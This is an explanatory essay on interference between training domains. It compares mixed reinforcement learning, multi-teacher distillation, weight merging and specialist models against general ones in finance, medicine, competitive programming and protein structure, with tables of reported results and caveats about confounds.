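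The mixed model beat the specialists in every domain except coding, where it was 2 points behind. It averaged 61.18 over the nine tests, compared with 61.57 for the distilled model, and took 58.3% as many GPU hours as training and distilling the specialists. When the researchers cut each specialist's training to 200 steps, so that the five together had as many steps as the mixed run, the combined model averaged 57.03.

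If the mixed model's batches followed the sizes of the five datasets, it trained on about 32,000 mathematics questions, counting repeats, while the specialist trained on 51,000. The mixed model still did better at mathematics, so training on the other domains must have helped, although the mixed model also had more training in total.

The advantage is less even across individual problems. The researchers report 16 gains, 11 losses and 3 ties on the 2025 AIME, but their table of scores shows 12, 9 and 9. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, since one extra success in 64 attempts raises a score by 1.6 points. By a rough calculation, only four gains and three losses are clearly larger than chance would explain. The four gains range from 21 to 50 points, and without those problems the specialist would have been ahead.

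The researchers also compared which weights reinforcement learning had changed in each specialist. In the layer they examined most closely, it had noticeably changed about 30% of the weights, and these were largely the same for any two specialists. Where a weight had changed in both, the changes pointed in mildly similar directions, especially among mathematics, coding and science. This suggests that the domains interfered little because they required compatible changes, not because each used its own part of the network.

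Mixing may still harm the model in ways that ordinary scores do not measure. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The starting model scored 83.3 on this task, the merged model 82.3 and the distilled model 81.0, but the mixed model scored only 58.1. The researchers attribute the drop to interference between domains. However, the mixed run was also two and a half times as long as any specialist's, and a specialist trained for 1,000 steps might have lost the same ability. They also used only one wording of the question.

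### Learning from several teachers

The distilled model in that comparison came from *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, which works as follows:

1. The developer fine-tunes a model on examples from all the domains.
2. Copies of this model go through reinforcement learning, each on one domain, and become specialists.
3. Another copy, the *student*, receives a question and writes an answer.
4. The question's domain determines which specialist serves as the *teacher*. The teacher processes the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
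5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the student then answers new questions.

Write $s_t$ for the question together with the part of the answer before token $t$, $\pi$ for the student's probabilities and $\pi_d$ for those of the teacher in domain $d$. The usual loss, as Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give it, is

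$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

averaged over answers that the student writes. Researchers call this the *reverse* KL divergence because the student's probabilities come first.

Suppose a student that is solving $2x = 6$ has written "x =", and that only two tokens can come next.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Log of teacher's probability over student's | Student after some training |
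|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 90% | +0.41 | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | −1.39 | 20% |

The divergence at this position is $0.6 \times (-0.41) + 0.4 \times 1.39 = 0.31$ before training and 0.04 afterwards. In practice, developers can use the log ratio in the fourth column as the token's advantage. If the student writes 3, training makes that token more likely, and if the student writes 4, training makes that token much less likely.

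Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens. Here the student gets a separate signal for each token, so it can learn where an answer went wrong. But the loss weights each token by the student's probability, so a teacher can do little to teach good answers that the student almost never starts to write. The student and its teachers begin as copies of the same model, which helps with this problem.

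The teachers stay fixed while the student learns, as in the distillation of Atari experts. Each question has only one teacher, so the student never gets contradictory targets for the same question. But the student learns from all the teachers, so gradients from different teachers' targets can still conflict, as in any joint training.

### Twelve specialists in Solar Open 2

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the South Korean company Upstage used this method on a model with 250 billion parameters. After fine-tuning and a round of mixed reinforcement learning, Upstage trained twelve specialists. Three covered reasoning in mathematics, science and code, five were agents for work such as programming, web search and handling office documents, and four covered behaviour such as following instructions, safety and declining to answer when appropriate.

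Upstage combined the specialists because each does best in its own domain but is "neither balanced nor deployable alone". It did not fine-tune the student on the specialists' answers, because the student would then get no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. It also left out the rewards for correct answers that some earlier versions of the method had added. This let the student write one answer to each question instead of a group, and so train on more questions with the same computation. Leaving out the rewards also makes the student less likely to surpass its teachers, which Upstage accepted because it wanted only to match them.

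Extra teachers add little computation, since each answer goes to just one of them. Memory is a bigger problem, because twelve models of this size do not fit on the GPUs together. Upstage kept all twelve in ordinary computer memory and loaded one at a time onto the GPUs, grouping the answers by teacher to reduce swaps.

The finished model scored 58.2 on a test of tool use, compared with 34.4 for its predecessor. It also has more than twice as many parameters, a different architecture and better training data, so it is unclear how much the method contributed. Upstage did not compare it with its twelve specialists or with a model trained on all the domains at once. The results therefore show that the method works at this size, but not that it works better than training on mixed domains.

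### Short answers and lost training

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) made such comparisons with a much smaller model of 3 billion parameters, trained on three domains. The table's last column shows the share of the specialists' improvement over the starting model that each method kept.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Following instructions | Average | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
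| Starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 | 0% |
| Three specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 | 100% |
| Three students with one teacher each | 23.15 | 21.71 | 49.80 | 31.55 | 88.0% |
| One model, mixed reinforcement learning | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 | 49.3% |
| One student, three teachers | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| One student, three teachers, rebalanced | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 | 83.4% |

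Standard distillation from three teachers kept only about a third of the gain and did slightly worse than mixed training. Instruction following suffered most.

Gao and colleagues first tested whether the teachers disagreed. They compared the highest and lowest probabilities that the three teachers assigned to each token. These differed by a factor of more than 2.7 for only 0.62% of tokens, and training without the tokens on which the teachers differed most made the student worse. Disagreement between teachers is therefore an unlikely cause. Conflict between gradients is still possible, because questions from different domains can push the same weights in opposite directions even if the teachers would agree about each question.

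The main problem was dilution of the instruction-following data. It made up 20.3% of the questions but only 0.99% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, while answers in mathematics and code averaged about 10,500. Since every token counted equally in the loss, mathematics and code received 99% of the training signal. Raising instruction following to a third of the tokens by adding questions would have taken about 34 times as many instruction-following questions.

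Gao and colleagues instead multiplied the loss on each instruction-following token by about 33 and the loss on tokens from the other two domains by about 0.7, which gave the three domains equal shares. This alone raised the average score by 1.17 points, almost all of it from instruction following.

Domains with equal shares of tokens can still come to influence the student unequally, because a domain's updates shrink as the student's probabilities approach those of that domain's teacher. Gao and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the domains in which the student was still furthest from its teacher. The opposite rule, which gives more weight to domains with small updates, made training collapse after 74 steps because it kept adding weight to what the student had already learned. They also recalculated the student's probabilities before every update, because they used each batch of answers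 for several updates and the student changed in between.

With all three changes, the student kept 83.4% of the specialists' gain. Most of the remaining loss came from distillation, since students with only one teacher kept 88.0%. Combining the domains removed less than 5% of the gain. Gao and colleagues report this result for one student model, so the figures could change in another run. The distilled model in *To Mix or To Merge*, which had five teachers, showed no comparable weakness at following instructions, and it is unclear why.

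### A student larger than its teachers

Specialists can also be smaller than the model that learns from them, so they take less compute to train. But a large student that just copies small teachers may end up no better than they are. To avoid this, Park and colleagues use the teachers only to speed up the student's own reinforcement learning.

At each token, their method calculates how the teacher's preferences changed during its own reinforcement learning, and writes the direction of that change as a vector $d$ of length 1. If $g$ is the direction in which the student's rewards would move its preferences, the adjusted update is

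$$g' = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d,$$

with $\lambda$ normally set to 0.5. For $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, it is $(0.9, 0.8)$. The part of the update that lies along the teacher's direction grows by half, and the rest stays the same. If $g$ points against $d$, the method strengthens the departure from the teacher too, though only gradually at first. When the rewards give no update, the teacher has no effect.

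The formula resembles gradient surgery, but it compares the student's update with the teacher's direction instead of comparing two tasks' gradients.

Park and colleagues trained four specialists with 4 billion parameters, each on one kind of generated puzzle, and a single student with 8 billion parameters on all four. With their method the student averaged 58.77% accuracy, 11.09 percentage points above mixed reinforcement learning and 14.12 above the specialists. The lead over the specialists is weak evidence about interference, because the student was twice the size of each specialist. The student's score is also an average over five points in training, so it partly reflects how fast the student learned.

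The same experiments include a fairer comparison, with separate 8-billion-parameter students for each puzzle. The table gives average accuracy on the four puzzles.

| Training method | Four separate students | One joint student |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.81% | 47.68% |
| Standard distillation | 42.83% | 43.10% |
| Park and colleagues' method | 55.18% | 58.77% |

The joint student did better with every method, although it trained on only half as many examples of each puzzle, so transfer was positive on average. With Park and colleagues' method, transfer was negative on only one puzzle, string manipulation, where the joint student scored 39.7% and the separate one 42.2%. Each puzzle had only 200 test questions, so that difference may be due to chance. All four puzzles were also short and artificial, and joint training might help less across domains as different as coding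 and office work.

### Merging the weights

Developers can also combine specialists without further training if they all started from the same model. The simplest way is to average their weights. With five specialists, however, this divides a change that only one of them made by five. *Task arithmetic* instead adds the changes to the shared starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_d (\theta_d - \theta_0),$$

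where $\theta_d$ are the weights of the specialist in domain $d$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the combined change.

A method called Ties-merging also deals with conflicting changes. It first drops the smallest changes, then chooses a direction for each weight and ignores specialists that moved it the other way. If three specialists changed a weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, a plain average would change it by +0.17. Ties-merging would choose the positive direction and average only the first two changes, giving +0.3.

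In the five-domain comparison, plain weight averaging scored 53.74 and Ties-merging scored 61.00, only slightly below distillation. For Gao and colleagues' models, task arithmetic kept 71.7% of the specialists' gain, twice as much as standard distillation from three teachers and more than mixed training.

The effect of merging depends on the choice of specialists. In *To Mix or To Merge*, merging the mathematics and coding specialists raised one mathematics score from 77.66 to 80.29. The same kind of merge lowered one coding score from 65.00 to 60.42, while merging the coding and tool-use specialists raised it to 66.49. Merging is thus asymmetric in much the same way as joint training.

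Many developers prefer distillation to merging, even though merging works well and takes less computation. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that they value distillation's flexibility, since they can change each teacher's weight during training. Distillation also works when the student and the specialists differ in size, as they did in Park and colleagues' work, whereas merging requires identical architectures.

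### Routing tokens to different experts

A *mixture-of-experts* model reduces the overlap between tasks inside a single network. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a *router* sends each token to a few of them. Solar Open 2 has 320 experts in each layer. A token passes through eight of them, plus one that all tokens use, so only about 15 billion of the model's 250 billion parameters are active for each token.

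Two tokens routed to different experts do not update the same expert weights. If the router chose at random, two tokens would share none of a layer's 320 experts about 82% of the time. But training batches contain so many tokens that random routing would still send every domain through nearly every expert. Domains use different experts only if the router learns to separate them. In X-MOD, by contrast, each module is assigned to a language in advance.

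Domains still share the attention layers, the router and the expert that every token uses. Upstage did not report whether the design reduced interference in Solar Open 2. It is more certain that the design lets the network have many more parameters without a matching rise in computation per token. In Huang and colleagues' theory, this extra capacity leaves more room for what rare tasks need.

### Why developers combine their specialists

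Gao and colleagues' three specialists together still scored 1.1 points higher than the best single model the researchers built. Getting that score requires all three models and a label for each question's domain. The researchers had such labels, but real requests do not come with them. A single request can also belong to several domains, such as one to analyse a spreadsheet, write code and explain the result. Running several large models also costs more than running one.

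Each of these specialists starts as a copy of a model that already handles every domain, and only its last stage of training makes it narrow. Once the student has learned from the specialists, the developer no longer needs them to answer users. Upstage, for example, trained a general model, turned copies of it into twelve specialists, and used those to build the general model it released.

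## Specialised and general models compared on the same tasks

A specialist model that answers users directly, unlike Upstage's twelve teachers, stays in use only if it does its job better or more cheaply than the available general models. Researchers have compared the two kinds of model in finance, medicine, programming contests and protein structure, mostly using finished systems that differ in many ways.

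### What a fair comparison fixes

A head-to-head test can show which of two systems to use without showing why it is better. To attribute a specialist's lead to less interference, an experimenter would have to match the systems on training data from the domain, number of parameters, training compute, running cost and tools. The first three already mattered when comparing joint models with single-task ones, while running cost and tools matter more when comparing finished systems.

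The compute needed to run a system depends on how many answers it generates as well as on its size. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so a specialist with 8 billion parameters that answers every question 44 times uses about as much compute as a general model with 350 billion parameters that answers once, assuming answers of equal length. Tools such as web search or code execution can supply what a model's weights lack.

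Companies seldom publish the size, data or training compute of their largest models, so comparisons with GPT-4 and its successors cannot hold these factors equal. The general model may even have had more training in the specialised model's own domain. If 3% of a general model's 12 trillion training tokens concern finance, it has 360 billion financial tokens, about as many as the best-known specialised financial model had.

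### Finance

That specialist was BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters built by the financial data company Bloomberg. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, combined 363 billion tokens of financial documents, such as news and company filings, with 345 billion tokens of general text, so only about half of the data was financial. They trained the model on 569 billion tokens of this mixture. Citing earlier specialised models, they argued that general models could not replace specialised ones.

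Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4. The table also includes BLOOM, an older general model with 176 billion parameters, and small models trained for each task. The last row gives accuracy, and the others give the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones.

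| Task | BloombergGPT | BLOOM | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news | 51% | 50% | 86% | 84% |
| Judging the mood towards a particular subject | 75.1% | 53.1% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82.2% | 76.5% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8% | 55.6% | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43.4% | 36.3% | 76.5% | 61.2% |

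BloombergGPT beat BLOOM on all five tasks with less than a third as many parameters, so training on financial text probably helped. But GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five. All three models had the same number of worked examples in their prompts, but the scores for BloombergGPT and BLOOM come from earlier reports, and the prompts may have differed in other ways. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models did better because they were larger. The comparison does not show whether the general half of BloombergGPT's training helped or harmed its financial skills.

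The small models did better against GPT-4 than BloombergGPT did. They clearly beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines and finding names, and also beat it at identifying how two named entities are related, scoring 56.3% to GPT-4's 46.9%. Each small model had the advantage of training on examples of its task, while GPT-4 saw at most 20 in its prompt.

The best system for finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical method much older than large language models. It scored 82.7% when trained on financial agreements similar to those in the test, but only 17.2% when trained on general text, which was below every result for GPT-4. Its lead therefore depended on training examples that closely matched the test.

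Specialised finance models are now often made by fine-tuning. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports that its models beat general Qwen3 models of the same sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on both financial tests and general reasoning. But in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), two finance-tuned models, Dianjin-R1-7B and Fin-R1, scored well below the general Qwen3-8B (39.99%) and Qwen3-14B (43.15%) at detecting errors in financial documents.

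The error-detection study attributes this mainly to the specialists' base models, and reports that fine-tuning on related tasks, such as answering questions or summarising, did not carry over. Both results are plausible, because fine-tuning can improve a model on the kind of task it is trained on, while a better base model also improves performance on other tasks. A specialised finance model can therefore fall behind when a stronger general model appears, unless its developer repeats the fine-tuning.

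*FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that recent models have largely saturated the older, narrow finance tests, and replaces them with 220 questions that finance professionals wrote about investment research. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, scores 46.4%, nearly as high as the leading proprietary models, at less than a quarter of the cost. Kimi K3 is a general model, so a model specialised for finance would have to compete with it on price as well as quality.

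### Medicine

Small medical language models once benefited clearly from pretraining on medical text. In 2023, the leading specialist model on medical examination questions was Med-PaLM 2, which Google had made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could beat it through better prompting alone.

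The Medprompt method first searches a training set for questions similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt, each with its answer and an explanation that GPT-4 wrote beforehand. GPT-4 then answers the new question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and a program picks the most common answer.

GPT-4 with Medprompt had the best published score on all nine sets of medical questions. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, it scored above 90% and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model. Med-PaLM 2 used up to 44 model calls per question, and Medprompt used about a tenth as many. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset while they developed the prompts. GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest, so overfitting to the test questions is unlikely to explain its scores.

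Two details weaken this result as evidence against specialisation. Medprompt retrieved medical training questions for every prompt, so GPT-4 used domain data too, although its weights stayed the same. The two systems also started from different general models. Fine-tuning GPT-4 on the same questions would have shown whether specialised training still improved its performance.

*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared general and specialist models on medical images. Without further training, the specialists often did better on the kinds of images they had been trained on. After light fine-tuning, the general models often matched or beat the specialists. But the specialists did not get the same extra training, and they might have regained the lead if they had.

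More recently, a specialised product has beaten general models on questions from practising doctors. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, tested OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinical questions, against Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which could search the web. The judges were 149 US physicians, who compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them.

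OpenEvidence scored highest on this measure for accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. For accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. Physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which probably hurt GPT-5.5, whose answer was usually the shorter one in each pair. The other three systems wrote answers of similar length, so length cannot explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini.

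The study may have favoured OpenEvidence. The company supplied the main questions from its own users and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. On a separate public set of health questions, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, by 14.1 points.

Feng and colleagues also discuss a study with the opposite result, in which general tools beat specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical measures. That study took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT accounts, and 12 physicians scored the answers one at a time. In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that won. Doctors may take different questions to different tools, so each result could be correct for the users whose questions were tested.

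Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users. They gave the general models little clinical prompting, and Medprompt had shown how much prompting can matter. OpenEvidence's choice of sources or style of answer could explain its lead even if its weights were no more specialised than its rivals'.

### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialised system with general ones from the same family. OpenAI built the specialised system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. It started with o1, a general model trained to reason at length, then gave it more reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing among many attempts.

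For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. The procedure ran them on test inputs that the model had also generated, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and scored the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit that human contestants have. OpenAI also tested its systems on simulated contests from the website Codeforces, with these results:

| System | Rating | Percentile among human competitors |
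|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, after more training on code | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, a later general model | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, but only 134 of those points came from changing its weights. The rest came from generating many programs and choosing among them, and that gain provides little evidence about whether a model should learn fewer tasks.

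o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 at the IOI, about average for a contestant. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have earned 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had therefore written many good programs that the selection procedure did not pick.

OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, and it scored 396 points with 50 submissions. To select them from about 1,000 attempts per problem, OpenAI simply took those that had used the most compute. Through reinforcement learning, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. For instance, it wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of a faster one.

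The models were given the same problems and the same limit on submissions, but their training differed. OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning than o1, and the version of o3 tested on the IOI also had newer data. So a better general model overtook a specialised version of an older one. Finding out whether specialisation had stopped helping would require giving o3 the same extra training and selection procedure.

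The selection procedure, at least, remained useful for other models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to generate many programs, then groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from them in turn. With this method, gpt-oss-120b became the first open-weight model to reach the gold-medal level at IOI 2025. A general model thus gained a specialist's skill through extra computation at inference, with no change to its weights.

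### Protein structure

Specialists have a much larger lead in predicting how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and their order can be written as a string of letters. A folding program takes this string and predicts the positions of the protein's atoms in space.

*Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested four chat models, without tools, on writing out the coordinates of one atom per amino acid for 180 proteins of at most 300 amino acids each. The table gives the average *TM-score*, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true structure.

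| System | TM-score |
|---|---|
| Random walk (each atom placed a fixed distance from the last, in a random direction) | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 |
| ESMFold, a specialised folding model | 0.83 |

The chat models nearly always produced output in the right format, but their structures were only slightly better than random. Interference is an unlikely reason, because Claude Opus 5.5 does well at a different protein task. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) describes results by Tu and Chen, who had models predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 did about as well as dedicated protein language models, though models from other companies showed little or no ability to do this.

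The same general model can rival specialists on sequences and fail almost completely on structures. Sequences are strings of letters, so a language model can learn from them as it learns from text. Structures require precise three-dimensional coordinates, which ordinary text rarely contains and a language model has to write digit by digit.

Liu and colleagues tested a way around this by connecting a general language model to parts of specialised ones. In their system, Calpha, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 receives a protein's sequence and features computed by ESM2, a protein language model. When a user asks for a structure, Qwen produces a special token, and a component from the folding model SimpleFold turns Qwen's internal states into coordinates. This component has 2.86 billion parameters and receives information about the protein only through Qwen.

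For comparison, they fed the ESM2 features directly into the same SimpleFold component, without Qwen in between. This direct version averaged 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917 on three sets of proteins, while Calpha averaged 0.808, 0.635 and 0.900. On chains of 100 to 299 amino acids, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On chains of 300 to 600, Calpha scored lower than the direct version by 0.044, 0.160 and 0.025.

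These two systems are much more similar to each other than ESMFold and a chat model are, since they share their training proteins, input features and the initial weights of the SimpleFold component. However, the direct version trained the whole SimpleFold component for 10,000 steps, while Calpha trained only a small connecting part for 30,000 steps and on longer stretches of protein. The deficit on long chains could come from the general model or from these differences in training.

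Earlier versions of Calpha help explain why specialists do so well. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller SimpleFold component from both pretrained and random weights. After the same amount of training, the pretrained version scored 0.672 and the random one 0.270, so most of the accuracy depended on earlier training with protein structures. In another test, they kept the language model frozen but replaced its structure tokens with a pretrained SimpleFold component that generates continuous coordinates. The score rose from 0.562 to 0.712, a gain that combines the effects of a better output format and more structural training.

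The information a folding model receives can matter even more. OpenDDE, another specialist, averages 0.938 on the first set of proteins when it can compare each protein with related ones from a database, but only 0.438 from the sequence alone, well below Calpha's 0.808 on the same proteins. A comparison that gave only one of the systems the database would mostly measure the value of the database.

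Teaching Qwen about proteins also lowered its accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 77.4% to 70.3%, even though a quarter of the language training was on general text. With only 15% general text, accuracy fell by another five points and folding did not improve. This is a case of forgetting, since Qwen had learned its general skills first. More replay of general text or a different training method might reduce it.

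A general model can run a folding program as a tool and get that program's full accuracy without learning folding itself. Liu and colleagues want a single model because reasoning in language might then improve the predicted structure, but they have not yet shown that it does. Until someone does, having a general model call a small folding program is a good way to divide the work.

Specialised systems for weather forecasting, genomics and chess also work with data unlike ordinary prose, but the protein results do not show how far general models trail these systems or whether they do so for the same reasons.

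### A medical specialist built from a general model

Many hospitals cannot send patient data to outside companies, so they need a model small enough to run on their own computers. The South Korean company NAVER introduced KMed-31B for these hospitals in November 2026. Its developers started from Gemma-4-31B-IT, a general open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, and specialised it through fine-tuning rather than through the choice of pretraining data.

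The developers divided medical work into open-ended examination questions, multiple-choice questions, diagnosis from a case description, and conversations with patients or clinicians. For the first three, a program can check the model's answer against a reference. Conversations have no single correct reply, so another language model grades each reply against a list of criteria. The developers trained one specialist model for each kind of work, then distilled the four into one student model.

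Their distillation starts from the change that training made in each specialist. If $q_c$ is a specialist's probability for a token and $q_0$ that of the pretrained Gemma model, the main signal for that token is

$$\Delta = \log q_c - \log q_0.$$

If the specialist assigns a token three times the probability that the pretrained model does, the token gets a signal of about 1.1. The method then subtracts the average signal over the tokens the student might have written, and drops the signal wherever it would move the student away from the specialist's probabilities.

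The developers trained separate versions to answer directly and to reason at length first. The table shows the results with reasoning.

| Test | Gemma-4-31B-IT | KMed-31B | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult health conversations (HealthBench Hard) | 23.80 | 51.48 | 42.26 | 36.14 |
| Conversations with clinicians (HealthBench Professional) | 41.97 | 59.18 | 69.20 | 66.45 |
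| Difficult examination questions (MedXpertQA) | 58.62 | 58.64 | 62.29 | 59.51 |
| Published clinical cases (JAMA Clinical Challenge) | 78.02 | 77.86 | 88.88 | 87.71 |

KMed-31B improved greatly at conversations but hardly at all at questions with fixed answers. It led on the difficult conversations partly because it wrote longer replies, which tend to meet more of the criteria. Without reasoning, its replies averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adjusting for length lowered its score from 41.87 to 25.25, below both GPT-5.6 Sol (41.21) and Claude Opus 5 (31.97), and reduced its gain over the original Gemma model from 18.9 points to 6.8.

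The model lost little of its general ability through specialisation. In the version without reasoning, accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 3.2 points, and scores in mathematics and general knowledge rose slightly. Scores fell by 2.7 points for following instructions and by 2.6 points for calling software functions. A hospital could therefore still use the model for most ordinary tasks.

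The developers also tried mixed reinforcement learning on all four kinds of work and found it hard to balance. In the version without reasoning, the mixed model averaged nearly the same as the distilled one on six medical tests (65.93 versus 66.14). It was better at conversations, but did worse than the original Gemma model on three of the four tests with fixed answers.

This apparent interference comes from comparing two runs with different starting points. The mixed run began from a model that had already lost 5.6 points on MedXpertQA because of fine-tuning on conversations, and mixed reinforcement learning recovered 2.3 of them. When the developers repeated the experiment with a Qwen model, the mixed version fell below the original on only one of the six tests, by 0.9 points.

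Other medical models show a similar conflict between conversation and examination tasks. Restricting a model to one domain therefore does not remove competition between its tasks, because they still share weights and require different kinds of answer.

### Who leads, and why

None of these comparisons uses equal training compute for the specialist and the general model. This includes the monolingual models that eventually overtook a fine-tuned multilingual one, if the multilingual model's pretraining is counted. The Atari specialist was the same size as Gato but probably trained far more on Atari. The causes listed in the table are therefore likely but have not been measured.

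| Case | Who leads | What was held equal | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT and GPT-4 on finance | GPT-4 on four of five tasks | Number of examples in the prompt | A stronger general model |
| Small finance models and GPT-4 | Small models at names, headlines and relations | Test questions | Training examples that closely match the test |
| Finance-tuned models and Qwen3 | Depends on the task | Model size, approximately | Quality of the starting model and match between training and test |
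| Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 on medical examinations | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Test questions | A different general model and better prompting |
| OpenEvidence and general models on doctors' questions | OpenEvidence in one study, general tools in another | Display of answers and access to sources, approximately | Product design and choice of questions |
| o1-ioi and o3 in programming contests | o3 | Problems and number of submissions | More reinforcement learning |
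| ESMFold and chat models on protein structure | ESMFold, by a wide margin | Proteins tested | Data format, structural training and built-in structure |
| SimpleFold with and without Qwen | Without Qwen on long chains, no clear leader on medium ones | Training proteins, ESM2 features and initial SimpleFold weights | Unclear, since training differed |
| KMed-31B and the Gemma model it came from | KMed-31B in conversations, about equal on examinations | Model size and running cost per token | Practice at conversations, and partly longer replies |

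## Whether interference leaves room for narrow systems at scale

Where specialist models beat general ones, freedom from interference may explain little of their lead. Interference might still make large narrow systems worthwhile if, in some domain, it degrades a general model's performance so much that a developer would rather train a separate model. Whether it does depends partly on what "narrow" means.

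### Three kinds of narrowness

A system can be narrow because of its training data, because of later fine-tuning, or because of rules about its use.

| What makes it narrow | Example | Its other abilities | How someone could get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A model trained from scratch on DNA alone | Never learned | Train it on other data |
| Fine-tuning | A general model fine-tuned on medical questions | Partly kept | Change the prompt or retrain it a little |
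| Permitted use | A general model licensed only for medicine | Fully kept | Break or change the rule |

Of the ways to make a system narrow, only restricting its training data clearly leaves it without other abilities. A model trained only on DNA can't write English, whatever the prompt. Fine-tuned models often keep much of their breadth (KMed-31B, for example, kept its mathematical ability), and a licence doesn't change a model's weights. The training data must also be narrow throughout, and about half of BloombergGPT's was general.

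A developer could also try to cut unwanted abilities out of a general model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested this with *pruning*, which deletes the parts of a network that matter least for a chosen task. The researchers trained small networks on two families of artificial tasks, then deleted as many neurons as they could while still able to restore a network's ability on one family by retraining. Often they could also restore some of its ability on the other family, because the two relied on overlapping neurons.

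Pruning worked better after extra training on the wanted family with a penalty on the weights:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

Each group $g$ contains the weights into and out of one neuron. A group with weights 3 and 4 adds $5\lambda$ to the loss, so training pushes a neuron's weights towards zero unless the wanted tasks need them. After this training, the researchers could not restore the unwanted family, however many neurons they deleted.

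Language models were harder to divide. Michaud and colleagues pruned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining, models with neurons deleted at random performed about as well as models without the neurons that had seemed least important for Python, so the method didn't identify a separate set of Python neurons. They didn't test whether the pruned models had lost their other abilities.

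### The argument for large narrow systems

The argument that interference leaves room for such systems has four premises:

1. At a fixed size, joint training makes a model worse at each task.
2. This cost persists as models grow.
3. Some developers will pay for a separate system to avoid it.
4. Their domain has enough data to train a large one.

At a fixed model size, joint training hurts performance on some tasks but not others. It usually hurt languages with plenty of text, while Cheng and colleagues' six reasoning domains hardly interfered with one another and similar robot tasks often helped each other. Joint training is most likely to hurt a domain that has abundant data and little in common with the rest of the mixture. Those domains are also the best candidates for a large specialist model, so the argument for narrow systems at scale can hold even if many other domains don't suffer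 from interference.

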